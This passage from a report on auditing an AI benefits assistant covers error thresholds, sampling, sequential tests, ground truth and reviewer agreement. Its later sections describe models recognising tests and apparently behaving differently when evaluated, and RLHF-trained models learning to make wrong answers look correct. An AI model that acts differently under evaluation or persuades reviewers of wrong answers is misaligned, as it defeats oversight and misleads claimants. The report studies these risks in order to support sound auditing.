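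The percentages are also low partly because they are calculated per sentence. There were 370 major errors in 450 notes, or about 0.8 per note. This average includes notes written with experimental instructions that worked badly. One of the best versions of the instructions produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. If the two were in different notes, 8% of the notes had a major error, and 25 notes are far too few to support a claim about a 1% rate. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from its product's prompts, so the authors had an interest in showing that better instructions solve the problem.

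The researchers then graded the harm that major errors could cause, using a scale adapted from medical device safety. Harm ranks higher if the injury is worse, the patient is not expected to recover soon, or more than one patient is affected. Those considerations carry over to benefits advice. The accompanying likelihood scale is less suitable because its "very low" category covers anything that happens less than 1% of the time, which could mean nearly 2,000 answers a month out of 200,000.

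Average harm can also be a poor guide. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 emergency visits, reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That is reassuring about a typical error, but a service with a low average can still make a few mistakes that seriously hurt someone.

### Setting the assistant's rates

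The operator and the department can set tolerable error rates by starting from the decisions claimants make. Claimants decide whether to apply, what to apply for, when to apply and which documents to include, and some decide whether they can afford a flat. The operator and the department can then grade errors by how much they would change those decisions and whether the claimant could undo the damage.

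| Grade | Invented example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | The assistant tells a tenant she can apply at any time this year. | She misses the 30-day limit and loses her rent support. |
| Moderate | It forgets to mention payslips. | She has to make a second trip to the benefits office. |
| Minor | It gives the wrong name for a form but links to the right one. | She applies as she would have anyway. |

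Serious and moderate errors are both material. To set a tolerable rate, suppose that one in twenty material errors costs a claimant a year of rent support at £35 a week, or £1,820, and that the rest cost about £10 each in fares and lost time. The average cost of a material error is 0.05 × £1,820 + 0.95 × £10, or about £100. If officials decide the assistant is worth having if it costs claimants no more than £1 per answer on average, the tolerable rate of material errors is £1 ÷ £100, or 1%.

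The £1 figure is a policy judgement that no auditor can make for the department. The department saves money by using the assistant, while claimants bear the cost of its mistakes, so groups that represent claimants should have a say in setting the figure. At the 1% limit, about 2,000 answers a month would be materially misleading, and about 100 of them would each cost someone £1,820.

The result also depends heavily on the mix of errors. If half of the material errors were serious, the average cost would be £915 and the tolerable rate would fall to about 0.1%. The practitioner should therefore record each error's grade, not just whether it was material. Officials could also ask for a separate limit on serious errors, perhaps 0.05%, although confirming such a low rate would take a much larger sample.

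Minor errors do claimants almost no harm, so the 5% rate has to be justified differently. Suppose a typical claimant asks four questions, and officials want at most one claimant in five to receive a misleading answer of any kind. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in four answers is 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the error rate. That chance reaches 20% when r is about 5.4%, which the operator rounds down to 5%. By the same formula, a 1% rate of material errors would affect about one claimant in 25.

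The parties should agree on these rates before anyone draws the sample. Auditing standards allow a practitioner to revise materiality when new information emerges, such as evidence that missed deadlines cost claimants more than expected, but a disappointing error rate is not a reason to raise the limit.

### Leaving room for missed and small errors

Auditors usually work to a stricter threshold than materiality, called performance materiality, which leaves a margin for undetected errors and for small errors that add up. In an example from the IAASB's guide, a company reports the waste from four sites, and errors become material at 5,000 units in total. The practitioner sets limits of 3,000 units for two sites and 4,000 for the other two. The errors are 2,550, 0, 1,977 and 1,052 units. Each is within its site's limit, but together they come to 5,579, so the report is materially misstated.

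This problem doesn't arise if the practitioner draws one sample from all of October's answers, and the IAASB's guide then allows performance materiality to equal materiality. But reviewers will still miss some misleading answers. If they catch 80% of the materially misleading ones and raise no false alarms, a true rate of 1% will look like 0.8%. The practitioner should then use 0.8%, or 1,600 answers, as the working threshold for Claim 1. If reviewers catch only 70% of misleading answers of all kinds, the working threshold for Claim 2 is 3.5%. The upper bound calculated from the sample, which allows for sampling error, has to fall below these working thresholds.

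Small errors can also add up within an answer. Suppose the assistant understates how long a decision takes and gives an outdated phone number. Either error might be minor alone, but together they could leave a claimant thinking the decision is overdue, with no working number to call. Reviewers should therefore list an answer's errors and then grade the answer as a whole.

Repeated errors need a similar check across answers. If 8,000 answers gave the same phone number that no longer works, the operator could still meet its 5% claim, but officials would want to know that thousands of people might be calling it. The practitioner can find these errors by grouping minor errors by cause. A tenant told to expect too much and another told to expect too little have both been misled, so errors in opposite directions should not cancel out.

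### One system, many readers

The benefits assistant has a fairly narrow purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot may have millions of users who want recipes, legal advice or help with homework. Critics can reasonably object that no single threshold fits them all. Materiality depends on the common needs of users as a group, and these users have few needs in common. Practitioners don't ordinarily consider how errors affect particular users whose needs vary widely, so they could end up ignoring the people with the most to lose.

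A low overall error rate can also hide a dangerously high rate on one topic. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are about medicines and 10% of those are materially misleading, compared with 0.5% of its other answers. The overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.69%. The operator could truthfully claim that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers were materially misleading, even though one in ten of its answers about medicines was. Real error rates also vary by question. The EBU found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

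The usual reply is to set thresholds by use, with a stricter one for medicines than for recipes. The IAASB's guide supports this, saying that most sustainability engagements are expected to involve several materialities. In one of its examples, different readers use the same information about a factory. Investors would be concerned after ten safety incidents, because that could lead to the factory's closure, but local people would reconsider working there after two, so the practitioner uses two. Similarly, if a pharmacist and a parent might both ask the chatbot about a child's dose, the threshold should suit the parent.

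Separate thresholds take more work, because someone has to sort conversations by use, and a rare use may need its own sample. If the operator also makes a claim about the whole system, testing each use separately raises the problem of the four waste sites again, so the working thresholds have to be tighter. Any list of uses will also leave some out.

The objection therefore rules out a single error rate for everything a general-purpose system writes, but not a claim about a specific use. An operator could set error thresholds for answers about medicines, benefits and tax, and seek assurance only for those.

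## Drawing the sample and working out what it shows

At ten minutes an answer, grading all 200,000 of the benefits assistant's October answers would take about 33,000 hours. The practitioner therefore grades a sample and works out the highest error rate still compatible with the result. This upper bound has to fall below the tolerable rate. We assume for now that reviewers judge every sampled answer correctly and leave no unresolved items, meaning answers they cannot classify as misleading or not.

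### The list to draw from

A sample represents only the answers that had a chance of being in it, so the practitioner first needs a complete list of the population, which here is the operator's log. If 2,000 answers are missing from the log and all of them were materially misleading, Claim 1 is false even if the other 198,000 were perfect. Answers can go missing for reasons connected with their quality, for example because a crash cut them short or someone deleted a conversation after a complaint.

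There is often a second record of how many answers the assistant gave, though usually not of what those answers should have said. The company that supplies the underlying model bills the operator for each request, and the web server also counts requests. The practitioner can compare these totals with the log day by day and ask about any gaps.

Some gaps in a sample are deliberate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. A benefits operator with similar exclusions should limit its claim to the kinds of conversation it sampled, since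 people who upload a rejection letter may get worse answers than people who type a short question.

Once the operator has frozen the log, the practitioner numbers the answers and has a computer pick some at random. The operator should have no part in the choice, because staff asked for "typical" answers will tend to pass over the strange ones. Taking the first 500 answers of October instead of a random sample would miss whatever claimants asked about later in the month.

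### From a clean sample to an upper bound

Suppose that exactly 1% of the October answers were materially misleading. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is sound is then 0.99, and the chance that n of them are all sound is 0.99^n. The practitioner wants a sample large enough that a system this bad would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time. For any error rate p, that means:

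(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the practitioner needs 299 answers with no errors. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Officials might want the separate limit of 0.05% for serious errors, which would require 5,990 answers with no serious errors.

The 95% confidence means that if the true rate is 1% or more, a practitioner who follows this rule will wrongly support the claim at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular claim is true.

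The size of the population hardly affects the sample size needed, unless the sample is a large part of the population. If the assistant gave two million answers, the sample would still need to be 299, but if it gave 1,000, about 260 would be enough.

If reviewers find an error, the claim may still be true, but it takes a larger sample to support it. With one error allowed, the practitioner adds the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

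0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The same reasoning gives 628 for two errors. It also gives an upper bound on the error rate for a fixed sample size and error count.

| Material errors found | Answers needed to support a 1% claim | Upper bound if the sample was 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 628 | 1.25% |
| 3 | 773 | 1.54% |

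Suppose the practitioner grades 500 October answers and finds that 15 are misleading, two of them materially. The observed rate of material errors is 0.4%, well under the operator's 1%, but the upper bound is about 1.25%. The sample therefore does not support Claim 1, though it does not refute it either, because 0.4% is still the best single estimate of the rate. For Claim 2, 15 errors in 500 give an observed rate of 3% and an upper bound of about 4.6%. This is under the 5% that would be sufficient if reviewers caught every error, but over the 3.5% working threshold that allows for the ones they miss.

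A sample of 299 answers is the smallest that could support Claim 1, but planning for a larger one is better. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.4%, 299 answers have only about a 30% chance of containing no material errors, so a system that meets the claim would usually fail the test. With about 1,200 answers, the practitioner could accept up to six errors, and the same system would pass about 80% of the time. The working threshold of 0.8% for Claim 1 raises these sample sizes, so the practitioner would need at least 373 answers even if none contained a material error.

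### Sampling more heavily where errors cost more

In a stratified sample, the practitioner divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Matching each group's share of the sample to its share of the population mainly protects against an unlucky draw, such as one with hardly any questions from the last week of October. The practitioner can also draw more heavily from a group where errors do more harm.

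Suppose 20,000 of the October answers were about deadlines and 180,000 were about other things. A plain random sample of 500 would contain about 50 deadline answers, too few to estimate their error rate well. The practitioner instead draws 250 from each group and finds five material errors among the deadline answers and one among the rest. Adding these up gives six errors in 500, or 1.2%, which is the wrong estimate for the population because deadline answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the population.

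To correct for this, the practitioner weights each sampled answer by the number of answers it stands for. Each deadline answer stands for 20,000 ÷ 250, or 80, and each of the others for 180,000 ÷ 250, or 720. The estimated number of materially misleading answers is 5 × 80 + 1 × 720 = 1,120, which is 0.56% of the population.

Sampling deadline answers heavily makes the overall rate less precise, because each error found among the other answers now counts as 720. A simple and cautious way to get an upper bound is to split the 5% risk equally between the two groups, calculate a 97.5% bound for each, and average the two bounds, weighted by each group's share of all answers. The bounds are about 4.6% for deadline answers and 2.2% for the others, which combine to about 2.5%. A plain random sample of 500 with three errors, a similar observed rate, would have a bound of about 1.5%. Other methods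 of combining the groups give tighter bounds, but sampling a small group heavily still reduces precision somewhat elsewhere.

Heavy sampling can save a lot of work on rare errors. The officials' 0.05% limit on serious errors allows 100 in the month. If serious errors occurred only in deadline answers, 100 would be 0.5% of that group, and 598 clean deadline answers would be enough, instead of 5,990 clean answers from the whole log. But a claimant can also lose a year's support because the assistant wrongly told her that she had too much in savings, so the practitioner would need good grounds for ruling such errors out before relying on the smaller sample. For future work on rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly propose sampling conversations where failure is more likely and then correcting for the bias. They point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations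 will probably not appear in a test of one million.

### Errors that come in groups

These formulas treat each graded item as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for 500 answers drawn one by one from the log, but not for items drawn in groups. Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 statements from 200 answers with five statements each. If the assistant misunderstood a question, several statements in that answer will probably be wrong, so grading the fifth statement adds less information than grading the first.

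Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing that one statement is wrong says nothing about the others in the same answer, and 1 if the statements in an answer are always all right or all wrong. With m statements per answer, a sample of n statements is worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five statements per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,000 statements are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. If all 1,000 were sound, ignoring the clustering would give an upper bound of 0.30% instead of about 0.66%.

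The benefits operator counts answers, but answers from the same conversation can also be correlated. To save reading time, a practitioner might draw 125 conversations and grade all four answers in each. If the correlation between answers in a conversation is also 0.3, those 500 answers provide about as much information as 263 independent ones, too few to support Claim 1 even with no errors. The correlation is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. Drawing each answer separately avoids the problem, but reviewers then have to read a different conversation for almost every answer they grade.

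### Extending a sample after looking at it

Two errors would have been acceptable in a sample of 628, so the operator might ask the practitioner to grade another 128 answers in the hope that they are all sound. But the 5% risk of a wrong pass applies only if the practitioner fixed the sample size in advance. If they extend the sample only when the system fails, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and the risk rises above 5%.

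Suppose a practitioner grades 299 answers and stops if there are no errors, but otherwise extends the sample to 473 and, if it still doesn't pass, to 628. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 9% chance of passing at one of these three points, nearly twice the intended 5%. More extensions would raise it further. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which someone checks a conventional test after every observation and is certain to get a false result eventually.

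Sequential tests are designed to allow repeated looks at the results. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. The practitioner starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the possibility that 1% or more of the answers are materially misleading. They must first choose a lower rate to bet on, say 0.2%. Each sound answer multiplies the money by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008, because sound answers are slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each misleading answer multiplies it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2.

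If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because on average the money is multiplied by 0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. If the true rate is higher, the practitioner loses money on average. No rule for when to stop can make either bet profitable on average, so the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in twenty. The practitioner can therefore check the total after every answer and stop as soon as it reaches £20, and the risk of a wrong pass is still at most 5%.

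This flexibility requires some extra grading. With these bets, the practitioner needs 373 answers if there are no errors, 574 if there is one and 775 if there are two, compared with 299, 473 and 628 for samples of fixed size. After two errors in 500 answers, they would have about £2.20, and another 275 sound answers would take them past £20. But they can't switch to this method after seeing the first 500 results, because they could then choose whichever bet suited them.

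Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of betting process, with the same stopping point of 20, to look for weak spots. Their auditor uses the results so far to decide which cases to check next. The first bet is against the system meeting a minimum standard for every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. If that bet succeeds, the auditor concludes that the system has a weak group. The second bet is against the auditor's search eventually finding such a group, and if it succeeds, the system passes. The second bet can't start until the auditor has checked an agreed number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully pass a system earlier.

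The first experiment used difficult science questions and a simulated system with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. The second experiment used real software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes using a language model. The minimum standard was 83% agreement with human annotators. Across 81 notes, the software agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the best version of the test needed fewer cases than any method that was not told where to look.

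The operator's claim needs far more cases than this. A few cases are enough to expose a category that is right 58% of the time when the standard is 83%, but even a perfect assistant needs hundreds of clean answers to show a rate below 1%. The researchers also note that an auditor who seeks out difficult cases can't estimate an average rate. Passing such an audit may mean little if the search was poor. In the science experiment, auditors with less flexible strategies often passed systems that had a weakness. The benefits practitioner could still use an adaptive search to look for a topic the assistant handles badly, and keep a separate random sample for the two claims.

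### Two OpenAI evaluations and what they support

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has measured factual errors on two very different kinds of sample and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it ran its new models and their predecessors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A judge model checked the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on individual claims 75% of the time. The results, published as a chart, were as follows:

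| Model | Claims with a factual error | Answers with a major factual error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the method is still a useful example because a representative sample can support a statement about ordinary use. If the judge model was right, about one answer in 21 from gpt-5-thinking would have contained a major factual error. When OpenAI published these rates, it did not report how many answers it had graded, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The figures also average over everything people ask ChatGPT, from recipes to medicines.

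OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly dealt with the averaging problem. It again used representative prompts, this time for GPT-5.2, and used a model to pick out those on five subjects, including law, tax and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% on all five. In the GPT-5 card, "hallucination rate" meant the share of claims with an error. If it meant the same here, a 1% rate could still leave an error in about 7% of answers that make seven or eight claims, assuming errors are independent.

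OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a different kind of sample, made up of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. In these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

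OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again used flagged conversations, and measured whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production", because it chose the conversations for being prone to error. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

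Flagged conversations are good for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes and for comparing models on difficult questions. But if many of the flags came from users of the older model, the sample over-represents questions that model happened to answer badly, so the comparison favours the newer one.

Reweighting can't turn the flagged sample into an overall rate, because nobody knows the chance that a user will flag an error. It worked for the deadline answers because the practitioner drew them and so knew each one's chance of selection. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the sample misses the errors that went on misleading them. The closest equivalent for the benefits assistant is its file of complaints. A claimant who still believes the wrong deadline will not have complained, but the practitioner can use the file to add missing items to the reviewers' checklists.

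The choice of sample can greatly change a rate. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also tested for harassing content on two sets of prompts. The model's outputs broke the harassment policy 17.8% of the time on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI estimated that the rate would be about 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower, on prompts representative of ordinary traffic. It had begun publishing such pairs a month earlier in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), where it used the representative figures mainly to check that a new model was not much worse than the last. OpenAI warns in both cards that these estimates are imperfect, and adds in the GPT-5.5 card that they sometimes have significant biases.

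### Why logged use is better evidence than test prompts

A practitioner could write 500 benefits questions and put them to the assistant instead of sampling from the log. This would be easier in some ways, because the practitioner could work out the right answers beforehand and would not need access to claimants' conversations. But the questions might not resemble what claimants ask, and the model may detect that they are a test and behave differently.

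Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that tests before release give only a narrow view of how a system behaves, and they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed its cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model can often recognize a test from its wording without being programmed to do so.

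Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious features such as exam-style questions. A model might also recognise a benefits question as a test if it neatly lists a tenant's rent, earnings, savings and moving date, since real claimants tend to leave out much of this.

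Newer models also bring up the possibility of a test unprompted. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra before its release. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

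Most of this research concerns deception and rule-breaking, so it does not show that a model gets more deadlines right when it suspects a test. But a model could plausibly add more caveats or check its sources more carefully under test, and the practitioner would then underestimate how often it misleads claimants. This hardly matters with logged answers, because real claimants received them, even if the assistant mistook some of those claimants for testers. The log also reflects the whole system, including the search for benefit rules and any faults in it that month, which a test of the underlying model alone would miss.

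An operator testing a new version before release has no logged answers from that version to sample. It can instead replay real conversations, keeping the claimant's messages and having the new version generate a reply. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and GPT-5.2 identified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. But one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than forecast. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays of coding work at OpenAI, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

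Test prompts remain useful for questions that are rare in the log. If only a dozen October claimants asked about support after a stillbirth, the practitioner would learn little about how the assistant handles the subject even from grading all twelve answers, and could write a hundred more questions to test it. The practitioner should report the results from these test questions separately, because no October claimant received those answers.

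## Establishing what is true without a reliable record

The sample sizes and upper bounds so far assume that reviewers grade every answer correctly. To do that, they need a reference record, which AI researchers often call ground truth: whatever the parties accept as the truth when someone checks an output. No single record covers everything the benefits assistant tells people, so reviewers have to combine several, and a few answers will stay unsettled even then.

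### What each kind of record can settle

The table ranks six kinds of record by how well they usually show whether a statement about benefits is true.

| Reference record | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or official register | What the rule was on a given date | Applying the rule may take facts the claimant never gave |
| System logs | What the assistant looked up and sent, and when | They don't show whether the rule it found was right |
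| Later outcome | What the benefits office decided | It comes late, and only for people who applied |
| Expert panel | How a rule applies to an unusual case, or how a claimant would read a vague sentence | Experts disagree, and can share a mistake |
| Supplied source document | Whether the answer matches the material the assistant used | The document may be wrong or out of date |
| General web pages | Where to find a better record | Sites copy each other's errors |

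A statute comes first because it determines whether a statement about the law is true. If the statute gives tenants 30 days to apply, the deadline is 30 days, even if an expert or a website gives a different one. Reviewers have to use the version in force when the assistant answered, which may differ from the one in force when they grade the answer.

The order depends on the statement. If the assistant says "I have looked up the current rules", the log of its searches may immediately show whether that is true, but the regulations won't. The operator keeps that log, so the practitioner also needs evidence that nobody has edited it.

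A practitioner can check the assistant's answers against the benefits office's later decisions, which are what matter to the claimant, but checking only against decisions would miss some of the most serious errors. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she has too much in savings to qualify, she probably won't apply, so there will be no decision to show that the answer was wrong. A decision can also differ from a sound answer. The office may refuse a tenant whom the assistant rightly told she would "probably" qualify, because she has since found a better-paid job or because the office made a mistake.

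Experts should cite the regulation behind their label wherever one exists. Otherwise the practitioner is collecting opinions about something that anyone could look up.

### Faithfulness and truth

Many tests of AI systems compare an answer with the documents the system drew on. This is convenient because the reviewer has both texts, but it shows only that the answer is faithful, meaning that the documents support it.

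Suppose the operator's file of benefit rules contains an old savings limit of £8,000 instead of the correct £10,000. A tenant with £9,000 in savings asks about rent support, and the assistant tells her she has too much to qualify. The answer is faithful to the file, but it could cost her a year's support. If the assistant had given her the correct limit from its training data, its answer would have failed a faithfulness test.

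The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and EBU published alongside their study of news answers, describes an answer that was accurately cited but out of date. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, citing a CBC story from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the membership to 32. ChatGPT, by contrast, cited a source with the correct information but still named Francis as the current pope.

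Answers can also slightly overstate their source. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked two small models three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university entry, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With no instruction to stay within the material, one model made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover. A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material reduced this to zero. Most of the remaining failures overstated the source. For example, where the material said of an English test that "most programmes require 6.5", the answer said "the score needed is 6.5". Mohammadi wrote the material himself and treated it as authoritative without testing whether it was true, so a perfect score would show only that a model had kept to the material.

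Faithfulness is still worth testing if the practitioner first checks the source. Someone can compare the operator's file, which might be forty pages long, with the regulations line by line. After that, if an answer agrees with the file on something the file covers, that is good evidence the answer is true, and reviewers don't have to look up the regulations for each of the 500 sampled answers.

### A procedure for labelling answers

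Reviewers read the claimant's question and, before they see the assistant's answer, list what a sound reply would have to contain, using the regulations and the operator's published checklist for that type of question. If they read the answer first, they will tend to overlook what is missing. For the tenant from the earlier examples, who moved in three weeks ago, the list would include the likely amount, the effect of her earnings, how to apply and the fact that she has nine days left.

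They then split the answer into statements they can check one at a time and choose a record for each. Suppose the assistant told her: "I've checked the current rules. Your savings are under the £10,000 limit, and with your earnings you would probably get about £35 a week. You can apply online. Most people get a decision within two weeks."

| Item | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| It checked the current rules | Log of the assistant's searches | True |
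| The savings limit is £10,000 | Regulations in force that day | True |
| She would probably get about £35 a week | Regulations, applied to the earnings she gave | True |
| She can apply online | Benefits office's guidance | True |
| Most people get a decision within two weeks | Benefits office's figures, if it publishes any | Unresolved |
| She has nine days left to apply | Regulations and her moving date | Missing |

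Finally, reviewers grade the answer as a whole. The missing deadline makes this one materially misleading, so it doesn't matter that nobody can settle the two-week claim. They should call an answer unresolved only if the unsettled part could change its grade.

Two reviewers do all this separately, without seeing each other's labels, the operator's own grades or any AI model's verdict. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author labelled 50 items from identical packets that hid the model's name and all machine verdicts.

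*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure on a larger scale. Ten doctors labelled AI answers to 3,800 German medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten labelled the answers to a core of 200 questions, and two labelled the answers to each of the rest. If those two produced no majority on an answer, a third doctor labelled the set independently.

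A practitioner should change two things about this design. The doctors saw a reference answer from a set of student flashcards, which could have led both of them to the same mistake. The researchers also excluded abstentions before taking the majority label, so the final label did not show whether a doctor had been unsure. An assurer needs a record of that doubt, and needs labels both for answers that nobody can settle and for answers that a particular reviewer is not qualified to judge.

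When the two reviewers disagree, a third reads both sets of reasons and rechecks the record, and can decide that the answer is unresolved. The third reviewer should also recheck some of the answers on which the first two agreed, because both may be wrong.

### Measuring agreement and missed errors

Suppose reviewer A flags 12 of the 500 October answers as misleading and reviewer B flags 10. Both flag 7 of the same answers, so 15 are flagged in total. The adjudicator confirms all 15, two of which are material. Another 15 answers remain unresolved.

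On the 485 answers they could settle, the reviewers agreed 477 times, or 98%. This sounds excellent, but almost all the answers are sound, so two people who flagged the same numbers of answers at random would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here that is (0.9835 − 0.9557) ÷ (1 − 0.9557), or about 0.63.

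Kappa can be hard to interpret when one label dominates. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two doctors gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because some scores were much more common than others. It therefore helps to report raw agreement alongside kappa, as *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) does. For rare errors, it also helps to report how many of the confirmed errors both reviewers caught, which here is only 7 of 15.

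That overlap gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. B caught 7 of A's 12, or 58%. If B catches 58% of all misleading answers and caught 10, there should be about 17 in the sample, so both reviewers missed about two. This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice errors independently. In practice, both are likely to miss the same well-disguised ones, so the true number missed is probably higher, which is a reason to keep a cautious working threshold, such as the 3.5% for Claim 2.

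### How often experts disagree

People agree fairly well on simple facts. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), two people judged a model's answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

The choice of labels matters as much as the questions. When Mohammadi first compared his own blind labels with an AI model's, they agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). He then added a label for parts that a model had answered correctly but with an unsupported claim. On a new set of 30, agreement fell to 18 (kappa 0.45). On review, Mohammadi attributed five of the twelve disagreements to his own errors and judged four to be borderline. An operator who adds a category for "slightly overconfident" answers will probably see a similar drop in agreement.

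Doctors disagree often enough to cause problems. Philipp and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.612 between pairs of doctors judging whether an answer was correct, but they had mostly picked questions on which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so agreement on more ordinary questions might be higher. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), doctors scoring responses to one set of cases agreed with each other 77% of the time.

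Even much rarer mistakes by reviewers can undermine a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are misleading. A reviewer who wrongly flags one sound answer in a hundred would flag about five in a sample of 500 even if the assistant were perfect, and five errors give an upper bound of about 2.1% on the rate of misleading answers. An adjudicator can remove most of these false flags if the regulations settle the point, but not if the dispute is about tone.

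### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys that experts write in advance contain errors too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck questions from six physics tests. On three of the tests, which draw on published exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The model had actually answered only four of them wrong. In the other 148, either the question or its key was faulty, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For example, the software gave no credit for a rope tension of P ÷ (3√6) because the key had √6 × P ÷ 18, which is the same value.

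Answer keys that experts write specially for a test can also be unreliable. Humanity's Last Exam consists of original questions from specialists, but 86 of the 98 apparent failures on its physics questions came from faulty questions or answer keys.

Medical benchmarks have similar problems. One emergency physician audited the reference answers in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, and rated 44% as fully correct and 29.5% as wrong. Some of the wrong answers confused drugs ordered during a hospital stay with those prescribed at discharge. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI model to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and the model found fault with 125. Some of those keys were out of date, and others had an equally defensible alternative. Both figures are provisional, since the first rests on one doctor's judgement and clinicians have yet to review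 the second. Most of the 612 were questions that leading models disagreed on or that every model had missed, so the share of faulty keys in the whole test is probably lower.

Correcting an answer key can introduce a new bias. On four of the six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues rechecked only the questions that the model had failed. They could therefore find right answers that the key had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that matched an error in the key. The benefits operator would have the same incentive to dispute every flagged answer and no others. The practitioner should recheck a random sample of passes as carefully as the failures.

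### Wrong answers that persuade reviewers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. A model trained this way might learn to make its answers look correct even when they are wrong, which would make its errors harder for reviewers to catch.

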